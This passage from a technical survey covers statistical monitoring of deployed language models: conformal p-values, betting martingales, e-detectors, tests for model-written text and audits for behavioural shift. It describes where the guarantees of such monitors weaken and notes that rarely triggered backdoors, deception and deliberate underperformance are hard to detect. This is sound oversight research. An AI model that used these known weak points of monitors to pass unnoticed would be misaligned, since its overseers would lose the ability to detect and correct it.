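The methods so far need some limit on how P and Q differ. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the classifier abstain, which allows any difference between P and Q, even when an adversary who knows the algorithm chooses the examples. The classifier receives labelled examples from P and the unlabelled examples it has to classify. For a detector, the labels would be "normal" and "anomalous", and P here would include both kinds of output.

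For example, suppose a detector uses only an answer's average token entropy, and an answer is normal exactly when this score lies in some unknown interval. Among 1,000 labelled answers, those scoring from 0.31 to 1.84 are all normal, and those at or below 0.30 or at or above 1.86 are all anomalous. Every interval that fits these examples classifies answers the same way except between 0.30 and 0.31 and between 1.84 and 1.86, so the detector abstains in those two gaps. Outside them it makes no mistakes, whatever users ask in deployment. On traffic like the labelled examples, it would abstain about 0.4% of the time on average.

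The general result covers any class of rules with bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way (2 for intervals). A follow-up paper, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), restates the guarantee for n examples and VC dimension d. The classifier gets at most a share of about √(d/n) of deployment examples wrong without abstaining, ignoring constants and logarithms, while abstaining on at most a small share ε of future examples from P. According to the same paper, a guarantee for such general classes provably requires unlabelled deployment examples.

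The classifier may abstain much more often in deployment than on the labelled examples. Abstaining is also an event, so its frequency in deployment is at most ε plus the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of labelled examples and deployment outputs. With ε = 1% and a TV of 0.03, a person would have to review up to 4% of outputs. If the two distributions don't overlap, the classifier may abstain on everything.

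The guarantee is also weak at the error rates a monitor needs. Bringing √(d/n) down to 0.01% takes about 100 million labelled examples for each unit of VC dimension. The VC dimension of a large neural network is typically at least as large as its number of weights, so a detector with a billion weights would need over a billion labelled examples before the bound even fell below 100%. The bound also covers all errors together, so a low overall error rate is little evidence that a detector catches rare anomalies. If one output in 10,000 is anomalous, a rule that never raises an alarm is wrong only 0.01% of the time.

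In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) make one decision for the whole deployment instead of one for each output. Their algorithm first tests labelled examples from training and unlabelled ones from deployment. If the samples pass, it returns a classifier with a guaranteed low error rate in deployment; if they fail, it gives no guarantee. The test must also pass, with high probability, when the unlabelled data in training and deployment have the same distribution, because otherwise a test that always failed would meet the requirements.

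The main aim is to make such certificates fast to compute. Traditional guarantees depend on a distance between the training and deployment distributions. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan note in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) that algorithms that run in practical (polynomial) time get no guarantee from these results without strong assumptions about deployment. They study intersections of halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that accepts an example when a weighted sum of its features is above a threshold, and an intersection accepts only examples that pass all of several such rules. A detector has this form if it passes an answer only when each of several weighted sums of the answer's entropy, length and other features is within a limit, but a typical neural network doesn't.

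Both approaches also assume that the same rule separates normal from anomalous outputs in training and in deployment. A legitimate change in the model's responses breaks this assumption. If engineers approve a new refusal policy, answers that the old labels class as anomalous are now normal, but the detector can still flag them without abstaining. Unlabelled data can't reveal this mistake, so someone has to label outputs produced under the new policy.

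## How dependence between outputs changes the guarantees

Outputs can depend on each other even when there is no distribution shift and each one, taken alone, follows the calibrated distribution. In language models, dependence has several sources:

- A model picks each token after reading all the earlier ones, so the tokens within a response depend on each other.
- The turns of a conversation share a user, a topic and a growing text that the model rereads every time.
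- Many users send the same prompt, and answers to one prompt resemble each other.
- A fault on a server affects everything it produces at that time, including answers to unrelated users.
- Agents that read each other's outputs can pass on an odd phrase or a mistake.

Betting monitors can handle dependence, because each bet only has to be fair given what came before. Dependence is a bigger problem for conformal p-values, because clustered outputs are usually not exchangeable.

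### How much a clustered calibration set is worth

Suppose an operator has 2,000 calibration outputs from 100 conversations of 20, and any two scores from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. If each score has a variance of 1, the sum of 20 independent scores has a variance of 20. Here the 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs add 0.3 each, which brings the variance to 134, or 6.7 times as much. Survey statisticians call this ratio the design effect:

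design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of outputs per conversation and ρ is the correlation. The average of the 2,000 scores is therefore only as precise as the average of 2,000/6.7, or about 299, independent ones. Longer conversations would barely help, because 100 of them can never be worth more than 100/0.3, or about 333, independent outputs.

The reliability of an alarm threshold depends on the correlation between alarms, which can be much lower or higher than the correlation between scores. If the scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3, alarms that fire on the top 1% of scores have a correlation of only about 0.05, and the design effect is about 1.9. But if a few unusual conversations score high from start to finish, the alarms nearly coincide, and the 2,000 outputs provide little more information than 100 independent ones. An operator can roughly check for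 this by counting how many conversations the highest calibration scores come from. If the top 20 all come from two conversations, those two largely determine the threshold.

Clustering has a limited effect on the average false-alarm rate. Suppose 2,000 calibration outputs come from 100 conversations of 20 outputs each, and the new output is drawn at random from another conversation of 20 that is exchangeable with those 100. The new output is then equally likely to hold any rank among all 2,020 outputs. At α = 1%, the ordinary conformal detector flags it if it scores above the 20th-highest calibration output. At most 19 calibration outputs and 19 outputs from its own conversation can rank above a flagged output, so it must be in the top 39. The average false-alarm rate is therefore at most 39/2,020, or 1.93%.

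The rate for a particular calibration set can be much further off. Its standard deviation is about 22% of the mean with 2,000 independent outputs, but about 100% of the mean if the alarms within each conversation coincide.

### False alarms per conversation

Dependence also affects how false alarms are spread across conversations. If each output has a 1% probability of a false alarm, a normal conversation of 20 outputs has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of at least one false alarm when the alarms are independent. If they always coincide, the probability is 1%. Whatever the dependence, it is at most 20%, the sum of the probabilities for the 20 outputs.

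The average number of false alarms is 0.2 per conversation in every case. If the alarms are independent, reviewers have to open about 18 of every 100 conversations, usually because of a single flagged output. They open only one in 100 if the alarms coincide, but the detector has flagged every output in that conversation.

An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per conversation of 20 outputs, and doesn't know how the outputs depend on each other, can set the rate per output to 1%/20 = 0.05%. In the earlier example, where normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves three standard deviations apart, this lowers the chance of detecting a single anomalous output from about 75% to 39%. The stricter threshold is unnecessary if the false alarms within a conversation all occur together.

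### Calibrating on whole conversations

The simplest fix is to pick one output at random from each calibration conversation. If the conversations are exchangeable, the 100 selected scores and the score of a random output from a new conversation are exchangeable too. The ordinary conformal guarantee then applies, but the operator discards 95% of the data.

Another option is to give each conversation a single score, such as the highest score of any output in it, and rank a new conversation's score among those of the calibration conversations. This controls the false-alarm rate per conversation, however the outputs within it depend on each other. The highest score can only rise, so the detector can raise the alarm as soon as one output crosses the threshold. Long conversations will cause more than their share of false alarms, since they have more chances to produce a high score.

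Whether the maximum or the average score works better depends on the anomaly. Suppose the 20 scores in a conversation are independent and the false-alarm rate per conversation is 1%. If one output's score is three standard deviations too high, the maximum detects it 39% of the time and the average only 5%. If every score is one standard deviation too high, the maximum detects the anomaly 20% of the time and the average 98%. A correlation of 0.3 between scores reduces the average's detection rate in this second case to about 27%.

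Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the outputs by using a hierarchical form of exchangeability. For the chat example, this means that conversations are exchangeable with each other and outputs are exchangeable within each conversation. With K calibration conversations, a valid p-value is then

p = (1 + sum, over calibration conversations, of the share of outputs that score at least as high as the new one) / (K + 1).

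The proof resembles the ranking argument above. If the detector had the whole new conversation, it would add up the shares for all K + 1 conversations, and by symmetry the new output would be in the top α of this weighted ranking with probability at most α. Because the detector doesn't have the whole conversation, the formula sets the new conversation's share to 1, the highest possible value, which can only raise p.

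The table shows how many calibration scores can be at least as high as the new score before the detector stops flagging it, again with 100 conversations of 20.

| Method | Scores used | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs pooled, dependence ignored | 2,000 | 99 | 19 |
| Hierarchical p-value | 2,000 | 81 | 0 |
| One output per conversation | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Highest score per conversation | 100 | 4 | 0 |

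At α = 5%, the hierarchical method is only slightly stricter than pooling. At α = 1%, a new output has to score higher than all 2,000 calibration outputs to be flagged. None of the corrections for dependence can produce a p-value below 1/101, so an operator who needs a lower false-alarm rate has to collect more conversations, because longer ones don't lower this limit.

Outputs within a conversation are rarely exchangeable, because later turns differ from earlier ones. The hierarchical guarantee still holds for a randomly chosen turn, but the 1% rate is an average over turns, and late turns may have a much higher rate. The operator can avoid this by calibrating each turn position separately.

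These methods treat every output as if it came from a new conversation. By the third turn, though, the detector has two earlier scores, which may show that answers to this user always look unusual, perhaps because the user writes in a rare language. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives a guarantee for new observations from a group, such as a conversation, that has already supplied some. The number already supplied need not follow the same distribution as the sizes of the calibration groups. The guarantee still holds only on average over groups.

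A false-alarm rate of 1% could mean that 1% of prompts trigger a false alarm every time. Lee and colleagues can give a stronger guarantee when each prompt is answered repeatedly and the answers are independent. They control the second moment, which is the average across prompts of the squared error rate. If that average is at most 0.01% (1% squared), at most one prompt in 10,000 can trigger a false alarm every time.

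The probability that two independent normal answers to the same prompt both cross the threshold equals the average across prompts of the squared false-alarm rate. An operator can therefore limit that average by calibrating on the lower score of each pair. Keeping it at or below 0.01% takes at least 9,999 prompts with two answers each. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, this stronger guarantee made prediction sets wider when the underlying model was poorly calibrated, but only slightly wider when it was accurate. For a detector, a wider set means a higher threshold and less power to detect anomalies.

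Calibrating by group fails when there is only one group. If a thousand agents all read the same message board, their outputs form a single group, so the operator needs many separate runs of the entire system to calibrate.

### Dependence that fades with time

Server faults link outputs produced at about the same time, rather than dividing outputs into separate groups, and the link weakens as the outputs get further apart. The β-mixing coefficient β(*a*) measures how much dependence remains after *a* steps. It is the TV distance between the joint distribution of the past and everything from *a* steps ahead, and the one they would have if they were independent. A process is β-mixing if β(*a*) approaches zero as *a* grows.

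Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, prove that the ordinary conformal threshold still approximately works for such data. They study prediction intervals, but in terms of false alarms the result is

false-alarm rate ≤ α + η,

provided the process is stationary, meaning that its behaviour doesn't change over time. If there is also drift, they add a TV term like the ones in the previous section.

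The proof obtains the penalty η by cutting the calibration data into 2m blocks of length a. Alternate blocks are separated by a gap of length a, so they are nearly independent, and standard inequalities for independent data apply to them. The detector itself does not divide the data into blocks and uses every calibration score. The penalty also includes β evaluated at the distance between the new output and the data used to build the score.

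To calculate η, the operator needs an upper bound on β(a). The proof allows a small failure probability δ and requires 4(m − 1)β(a) to be less than δ. With m = 2,000 and δ = 0.1%, β(a) has to be below about one in eight million. If β(a) falls at least as fast as 1/aᵇ for some b above 1, the penalty can shrink as the calibration set grows at the same rate as for independent data, as long as δ doesn't have to shrink too quickly. Many standard time-series models easily meet this decay condition because their dependence fades exponentially.

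The penalty may still be too large for a low false-alarm rate. If β(a) halves with every output, α is 1% and there are 100,000 calibration outputs, the formula gives a penalty of nearly 3 percentage points, so the operator can guarantee only a rate of about 4%. An earlier version, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022), refines the formula for small α. This reduces the penalty to about 0.2 points for independent data, but it barely helps in this example because most of the penalty comes from the terms for dependence. The researchers also note that there is no obvious way to adjust the threshold to restore the exact guarantee.

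Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove a much smaller bound on the loss than Oliveira and colleagues do. Let τ be the number of steps it takes for the dependence to become negligible. Oliveira and colleagues' bound is of order √(τ/n). Barber and Pananjady's is of order τ/n, which they prove can't be improved in general for stationary β-mixing data. If τ is 20 and n is 100,000, the bounds are 1.4% and 0.02%, ignoring constants.

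Barber and Pananjady's argument moves whole blocks of outputs. The drift bound in the previous section relies on swapping single outputs, but a swap moves an output away from its neighbours, which can change the joint distribution a lot when neighbours are strongly dependent. Take ten outputs, the last of which is new. Deleting outputs 3 to 7 leaves the sequence 1, 2, 8, 9, 10. Deleting outputs 4 to 8 and putting the later block first gives 9, 10, 1, 2, 3. Each sequence is a block of two followed by a block of three, with a gap in time between the blocks. If the dependence has faded across the gap, the two sequences have almost the same distribution, although one ends with the new output and the other with output 3. The new output is therefore nearly interchangeable with output 3, and similar rearrangements cover the other positions. Deleting τ calibration scores changes the new output's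 rank by at most τ, which explains the loss of about τ/n.

This loss must be small compared with α. At α = 0.01%, a loss of 0.02% could triple the false-alarm rate, and the operator would need millions of calibration outputs to make the loss negligible.

Experiments by Oliveira and colleagues fit this account. They used 500 calibration points and aimed for a 10% miss rate, the counterpart of a false-alarm rate. In one simulation, each value was λ times the previous one plus random noise. The miss rate stayed below 11% for λ up to 0.99 and rose substantially only at 0.999 and above. On real climate data, the weighting method designed for drift narrowed the prediction intervals by less than 4% and took over 600 times as long to run.

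Errors can still come in bursts. In minute-by-minute oil prices from 2021, the overall miss rate was at most 10.5%, but during volatile periods it was 12.9% with 500 calibration points and 10.7% with 5,000. All these tests used target error rates between 5% and 15%, so they provide little evidence about how a detector with a target of 0.1% would perform.

An operator can also leave gaps in the calibration data. Suppose server faults last at most about two hours, and the operator keeps one output for every two hours of a 30-day log, leaving 360 calibration outputs. Replacing dependence with independence one gap at a time changes the joint distribution of the calibration outputs and the new output by at most 360 × β(2 hours), so the false-alarm rate rises by at most that amount. To keep the increase below 0.1 percentage points, β(2 hours) must be below about one in 360,000. With only 360 calibration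 outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/361, or 0.28%.

Given Barber and Pananjady's result, there is little reason to discard so much data if only the average false-alarm rate matters. Gaps are more useful for methods that need independent calibration outputs, such as corrections that hold for a particular calibration set.

Operators cannot determine β(a) directly from a deployed model's logs. They can measure how strongly scores two hours apart correlate, but β(a) covers every possible relationship between the whole past and the whole future. Knowledge of the system may help. If servers restart every night and keep no memory, most links between one day's outputs and the next are gone. But an agent's permanent notes may let old outputs keep influencing new ones indefinitely, so β(a) need not approach zero.

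### Tests that allow for the whole history

A test on a single response can't rely on dependence fading as the text goes on, because a token can depend on the first word of the prompt. The hallucination test of Villani and colleagues assumed that token entropies within an answer are i.i.d. *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities* (Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its test is "zero-shot" because it needs no training examples, but it does need the prompt and the probabilities that a known model A gives to every token.

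Like *API-TAIL*, the test measures how far a text's surprisal exceeds what the model would expect, but it takes a plain average over the tokens:

D = average of −log p(token) − average entropy.

If A wrote the text, D should be close to zero.

At each position, the actual surprise minus the expected surprise averages zero given all the earlier tokens, whatever those tokens were. The running total is therefore a martingale, like the net winnings of a gambler in a fair game. The terms may depend on each other in complicated ways, but they are uncorrelated, so they tend to cancel out as the text gets longer. A single term can be very large when A gives a token a tiny probability. Radvand and colleagues show that such terms are rare enough to prove a bound for text of N tokens written by A with a vocabulary of size V:

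P(|D| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−N × u × min(1, u)), where u = t/(c × log V).

The researchers take "not written by A" as their null hypothesis. If A is the normal model, as in most of the cases here, this formula bounds the false-alarm rate without any assumption about other sources. But the formula doesn't supply a usable threshold, because the paper gives no value for the constant c. If c were 1, bringing the bound to 1% would take about 17,600 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a threshold of t = 0.2. Doubling c would quadruple that number.

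The formula also requires A's probabilities to be exactly right, including the sampling temperature. Suppose every token is a choice between a likely and an unlikely word, and the model gives the unlikely word a probability of 10% when its true frequency is 12%. D is then on average about two standard deviations too high after 1,000 tokens and nearly seven after 10,000, so longer texts lead to more false alarms.

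The guarantee on misses needs two further assumptions. The first is that every probability is either zero or above some fixed minimum, which Radvand and colleagues justify by the limited precision of computers. The second is that the other source differs from A, in average Kullback–Leibler divergence, by more than A's entropy. A human author may meet this demanding condition, but a slightly quantized copy of A almost certainly won't. The researchers point out that the proof needs only a gap between the average surprise of the other source's text and A's entropy. The test can't detect a source for which the two are equal.

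A second test is for an organisation that permits some known models and forbids others. It reports a violation when the text is less surprising under a forbidden model than under every permitted model. The rates of false alarms and misses both fall exponentially with the length of the text if the models differ by at least some minimum average divergence. The bound on false alarms grows in proportion to the number of forbidden models. The researchers tried the test on 300-token continuations of news and Wikipedia passages, with one of four models forbidden and the other three permitted. The false alarm rate was 0–2%. The miss rate was 0–4% for three of the models, but for Llama 3 it was 14% on news and 10% on Wikipedia.

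In another experiment, Radvand and colleagues used the single-model test to separate model text from human text. They set the threshold from the data so that 1% of human texts passed as the model's. On Wikipedia passages, the test then missed 4% of Llama 3's own texts, 8% of GPT-NeoX's and 28% of Qwen's. On news, the highest miss rate was 3%. These are false-alarm rates if the model's text counts as normal. The error rate can therefore be high at the length of an ordinary answer, despite the proof that errors shrink exponentially.

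### Normal sources that differ from each other

Outputs can also seem dependent because they come from different sources, each with its own normal behaviour. Suppose a company runs a model for many customers, and the frequency of some feature is spread evenly between 6% and 14% across customers. If a customer's frequency is unknown, their earlier outputs give information about it and so help predict later ones, which means that outputs from the same customer are correlated. The correlation is only about 0.006, but with 1,000 outputs per customer the design effect is 6.9, so each customer's outputs give as much information about the overall frequency as about 145 independent ones.

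In *Exponentially Consistent Low Complexity Tests for Outlier Hypothesis Testing with Distribution Uncertainty*, Diao, Wang and Zhou (2025) look for anomalous sources instead of anomalous outputs. The data are several sequences, such as the outputs for each customer. Most are normal, and each normal sequence has its own distribution within a distance δ of an unknown centre. The rest are outliers, with distributions within δ of another unknown centre. The observations within each sequence are i.i.d., so the method allows for differences between sources but not for dependence within them.

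The outliers can be identified reliably only if

smallest distance between a normal and an anomalous source > largest distance between two sources of the same kind.

In the running example, the centres are frequencies of 10% and 50%. With δ = 0.04, normal sources lie between 6% and 14% and anomalous ones between 46% and 54%. The smallest distance between the groups is 32 percentage points and the largest distance within a group is 8, so the condition holds. It fails at δ = 0.1, where three sources might have frequencies of 0%, 20% and 40%, with the middle one equally far from the other two. The robust test of Saha and Ramdas can tolerate any δ below 0.2 in this example because it is given both centres.

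When the condition holds, the error probability falls exponentially with the number of outputs per source. If 100 outputs per source give an error probability of 1%, 200 give roughly 0.01%. These results describe long sequences, so they don't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate for a given sample.

The best known test compares every possible set of outliers, which quickly becomes impractical. With five outliers among 100 sources, there are about 75 million sets. Diao and colleagues instead score each source separately and select those with the highest scores, and their test's errors still fall exponentially. They treat two sources as identical if moving each one's distribution by at most δ could make them match.

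If the number of outliers is unknown, the test can also raise an alarm when there are none, or report none when there are some. Diao and colleagues prove that the probabilities of these errors fall exponentially too, but when outliers exist, error probabilities fall more slowly than they would if the number were known.

The method needs no calibration set, because the majority of sources defines what is normal. It therefore assumes that fewer than half of the sources are anomalous. If a faulty update reaches 90 of 100 customers, the method will flag as anomalous the ten customers whose model still works.

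## Monitoring a deployed model continuously

An operator who tests a model's outputs every day at the 5% level can expect 365 × 0.05, or about 18, false alarms a year from a model that works perfectly. If each day's test uses new data, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after two weeks and reaches 99% after three months. Farran (2026) argues in *When Your Model Stops Working* that the usual mix of rolling tests and alert thresholds has this flaw.

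Dividing the 5% among 365 days, at about 0.014% per day, maintains the guarantee for only one year. ADWIN, a popular tool for detecting drift, adjusts the length of its data window and limits the false-alarm probability within each window. Farran points out that this limit doesn't apply to the whole run, because the number of implicit tests grows with the stream.

### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

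A continuous monitor can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, as betting monitors do using Ville's inequality. Alternatively, it can guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the average number of outputs before a false alarm when nothing is wrong. A daily test at the 5% level has an average run length of 20 days.

The average run length is usually the better target for a service that runs indefinitely. Every new output is another opportunity for a false alarm, so a monitor that must have a 99% chance of never raising one has to require more evidence as time passes. This makes it slower to detect changes that come late. The stricter guarantee suits an audit that ends with a verdict, especially if a false alarm would mean wrongly accusing a provider.

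A monitor's average run length, the mean number of outputs before a false alarm, can hide early false alarms. If a monitor raises a false alarm immediately half the time and after 40,000 outputs the other half, its average run length is about 20,000.

### Conformal test martingales

An operator who has only a stream of anomaly scores, and no model of how they are distributed, can get fair bets from a conformal test martingale. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

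1. Give each output an anomaly score when it arrives.
2. Rank the score among all scores so far, including itself: p = (number of higher scores + U × number of equal scores) / (number of scores so far). U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
3. Before seeing p, choose a payoff function that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The function 1.5 − p bets on small p-values, 0.5 + p bets on large ones, and a constant 1 is no bet at all.
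4. Multiply the money by the payoff, and raise an alarm when it reaches 1/α.

If the outputs are exchangeable, each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, by the same ranking argument as for a single conformal p-value. The p-values are also independent, because the rank of the latest score among the first t is independent of the order of the other t − 1, and so of the earlier p-values. Every bet is therefore fair given the earlier p-values, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

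The proof depends on adding each new score to the comparison set. If the operator ranked every output against one fixed calibration set, the p-values would be correlated. A bettor could gradually learn how that set was unusual and then make money even though nothing was wrong.

The payoff 1.5 − p increases the money by at most 50% per output. Even if every new output scores higher than all the earlier ones, an alarm at α = 1% takes 12 outputs. If a fault spreads the p-values evenly between 0 and 0.5, the money grows by about 24% per output and the alarm takes about 21 outputs.

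If the monitor doesn't raise an alarm soon enough, the evidence of a fault weakens, because faulty outputs join the normal ones in the comparison set and later faulty outputs start to look ordinary. If a fault begins after 1,000 normal outputs and continues for another 1,000, half of the comparison set is faulty.

### Restarting the evidence with e-detectors

Late changes are also hard to detect because a bettor usually loses money while the system is normal. In the running example, each bet multiplies the bettor's money by 5 if the output has the feature and by 0.56 if it doesn't, so 1,000 normal outputs typically shrink one dollar to about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ dollars. If the anomaly begins then, the bettor needs about 720 outputs to get back to one dollar and nine more to reach 100 dollars.

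An e-detector solves this problem by starting a new game with a fresh dollar at every output. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo developed the method, and Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, explain how it works. If all the games place the same bets, their total money M follows a simple rule:

new M = (1 + old M) × payoff.

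In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the detector raises an alarm when M, the total wealth across all games, reaches a threshold c. CUSUM instead uses the largest wealth in any single game.

On normal outputs, the average run length is at least c. No game makes money on average, and one dollar is staked per output, so the expected total at the time of the alarm is at most the expected number of outputs. The total at the alarm is at least c, so the expected number of outputs is also at least c.

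With c = 1,000, the alarm goes off about 14 outputs after the anomaly in the running example begins, no matter when that is. A service with a million outputs a day needs c = 365 million to average no more than one false alarm a year. This threshold lengthens the delay only to about 39 outputs, because the money grows exponentially.

An operator who wants to bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm can divide a single dollar among all possible starting times. Farran gives the game that starts at output t a stake of 1/(t(t + 1)) dollars. These stakes add up to one dollar, so Ville's inequality applies to the games' combined value. But the game that starts at the millionth output has a stake of only about a trillionth of a dollar, so in the running example it needs about 63 outputs to reach 100 dollars, compared with nine for a game that starts with a full dollar.

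### Auditing a model for behavioural shift

Betting can also show whether a model's behaviour has changed since its last full evaluation. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for developers who keep fine-tuning a model and for regulators who have certified one. The auditor needs access to the current model and to the original as a reference, plus a scorer that rates each answer from 0 to 1 on a behaviour such as toxicity.

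Both models answer the same prompt, and the scorer gives the reference answer a score b and the current answer a score b′. A small neural network φ, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, tries to tell the two models apart. The auditor then multiplies the money by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

and raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α. Here ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the bet is fair or worse.

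For example, suppose φ is −0.2 for toxic answers and 0.2 for all others. The numerator is 1.4 if only the current model's answer is toxic, 0.6 if only the reference answer is, and 1 otherwise. If the toxicity rate has risen from 10% to 20%, the numerator averages 1.04, so the bet makes money with ε = 0 but not with ε = 0.04. Changes in what users ask can't cause false alarms, because the auditor chooses the prompts and sends them to both models.

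Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each. They used α = 5%, no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts per test. The test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself over 4,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

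They also fine-tuned Llama on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, which made its answers more toxic. With ε = 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, the test detected all five fine-tuned versions every time. It detected each version less often as they raised ε towards that version's real distance from the original. For one version, 3 of 24 tests still raised an alarm at two settings where ε exceeded the estimated distance. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms in 24 tests would occur about 12% of the time.

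A test of translation quality needed far fewer prompts. Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0072, the distance between Llama's results with and without worked examples in the prompt. The test distinguished Llama from Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs.

The test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger. It also requires a way to score the behaviour, which is still an open problem for deception and deliberate underperformance.

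### Adapting to harmless changes in the inputs

An operator who monitors live traffic can't choose the prompts, so an ordinary conformal test martingale may raise an alarm just because users' requests have changed. Prinster and colleagues built WATCH to adapt to mild shifts of this kind before raising an alarm. It runs two martingales, one that uses only the inputs and a main one that scores how far the model's predictions are from the true outcomes.

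When the input monitor passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate how the inputs have shifted, and the main monitor switches to weighted conformal p-values. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, the input monitor helps explain why. If both monitors have detected a change, the inputs have probably shifted too far for WATCH to adapt. If only the main monitor has, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

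In an experiment with medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs towards cases that were easier to predict. The standard martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals had become more reliable, while WATCH adapted to the shift and raised no alarm. On small photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for a mixture of clean and slightly brightened images, but it did when 70% of the images were severely brightened.

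The table shows how quickly different monitors detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, measured as the average number of observations before an alarm. The alternative method directly tracks how often the true value falls outside the prediction interval.

| Data set | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Tracking errors, 1% chance | Tracking errors, average run length of 20,000 |
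|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 102 | 537 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 156 | 603 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 143 | 803 | 193 |

Replacing the strict guarantee with an average run length shortened WATCH's delay by 12–18%. The change shortened the alternative method's delay far more, and the two methods were then about equally fast on the bike data.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes the classifier estimates the shift correctly, so a poor estimate can also cause an alarm. To save computation, WATCH stops adding points to the comparison set once it starts adapting. The p-values are then computed from the same fixed set, so the independence the proof requires should hold only approximately.

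The proof needed a correction because early versions of the paper omitted the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap after using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and added a counterexample with three observations. They state that their experiments are unaffected because the condition holds for the shifts they test. They ran no experiments with language models, and list monitoring foundation models and AI agents as future work.

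### Monitoring errors directly

Sometimes the operator doesn't mind any change in the data as long as the system makes few mistakes. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the null hypothesis that the expected loss at every step, given everything that came before, is at most some limit r. The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the error in each decision. The bettor chooses a stake λ in advance and multiplies the money by

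1 + λ × (loss − r).

If the expected loss is at most r, this bet is fair or worse, however the inputs or outputs have shifted.

An operator could use this method to check an anomaly detector's false-alarm rate. The loss is 1 whenever a reviewer finds that a flagged output was normal, and 0 otherwise, so reviewers need to look only at flagged outputs. With r = 1% and λ = 4, each false alarm multiplies the money by 4.96, and every other output multiplies it by 0.96. If the false-alarm rate has risen to 5%, the money typically reaches 20 dollars, enough for an alarm at α = 5%, after about 73 outputs. Monitoring the miss rate would take more work, because reviewers would also have to check outputs that the detector hadn't flagged.

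Timans and colleagues run one such monitor for every candidate threshold and discard a threshold when its monitor's wealth reaches 1/α. The guarantee holds over time only for each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching between the remaining thresholds.

### Monitoring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. Farran's PITMonitor checks for changes in calibration using the probability integral transform, which is the position of the actual outcome within the distribution the model predicted. If the outcome falls at the 90th percentile, the value is 0.9. A calibrated model produces values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident model produces too many near the ends.

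PITMonitor ranks each new value among all those so far and bets on the resulting p-values. It learns from past p-values which ranges have become more common, and it divides its dollar among starting times as described above. The null hypothesis is only that the distribution of values stays the same, so a model that has always been overconfident doesn't trigger an alarm, but one that becomes better calibrated can.

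Farran simulated 10,000 streams of data, each with 2,500 normal samples and then 2,500 after a change. The table gives the mean delay in samples.

| Type of change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, across all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, over 500 samples | 189 | 27 |
| Local, expanding in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and ADWIN in 0.9%. Both detected the change in all the remaining streams, so ADWIN had fewer false alarms and more detections. PITMonitor's advantage is that its false-alarm probability stays at or below 5% however long monitoring lasts, whereas ADWIN's 0.9% applies only to 2,500 samples of this benchmark. Two other detectors, run with their default settings, raised false alarms in over 97% of streams.

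PITMonitor may also miss changes that come after a long stable period. By then it has learned the normal pattern so thoroughly that it needs many new samples to change its bets, and evidence of the change may fade in the meantime.

### Learning what to bet on

The monitors for live traffic described so far use scores that someone chose in advance. Zhou and colleagues let the bettor learn which change to look for as the data arrive. At each step, the bettor uses earlier outputs to choose a function f that should be larger after the suspected change. The payoff is

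1 + λ × (f(new output) − average of f over the calibration set),

and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the money.

One version finds f by training a classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another uses a language model to generate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The language model must answer these questions consistently over time, so an unannounced update to it could cause a false alarm.

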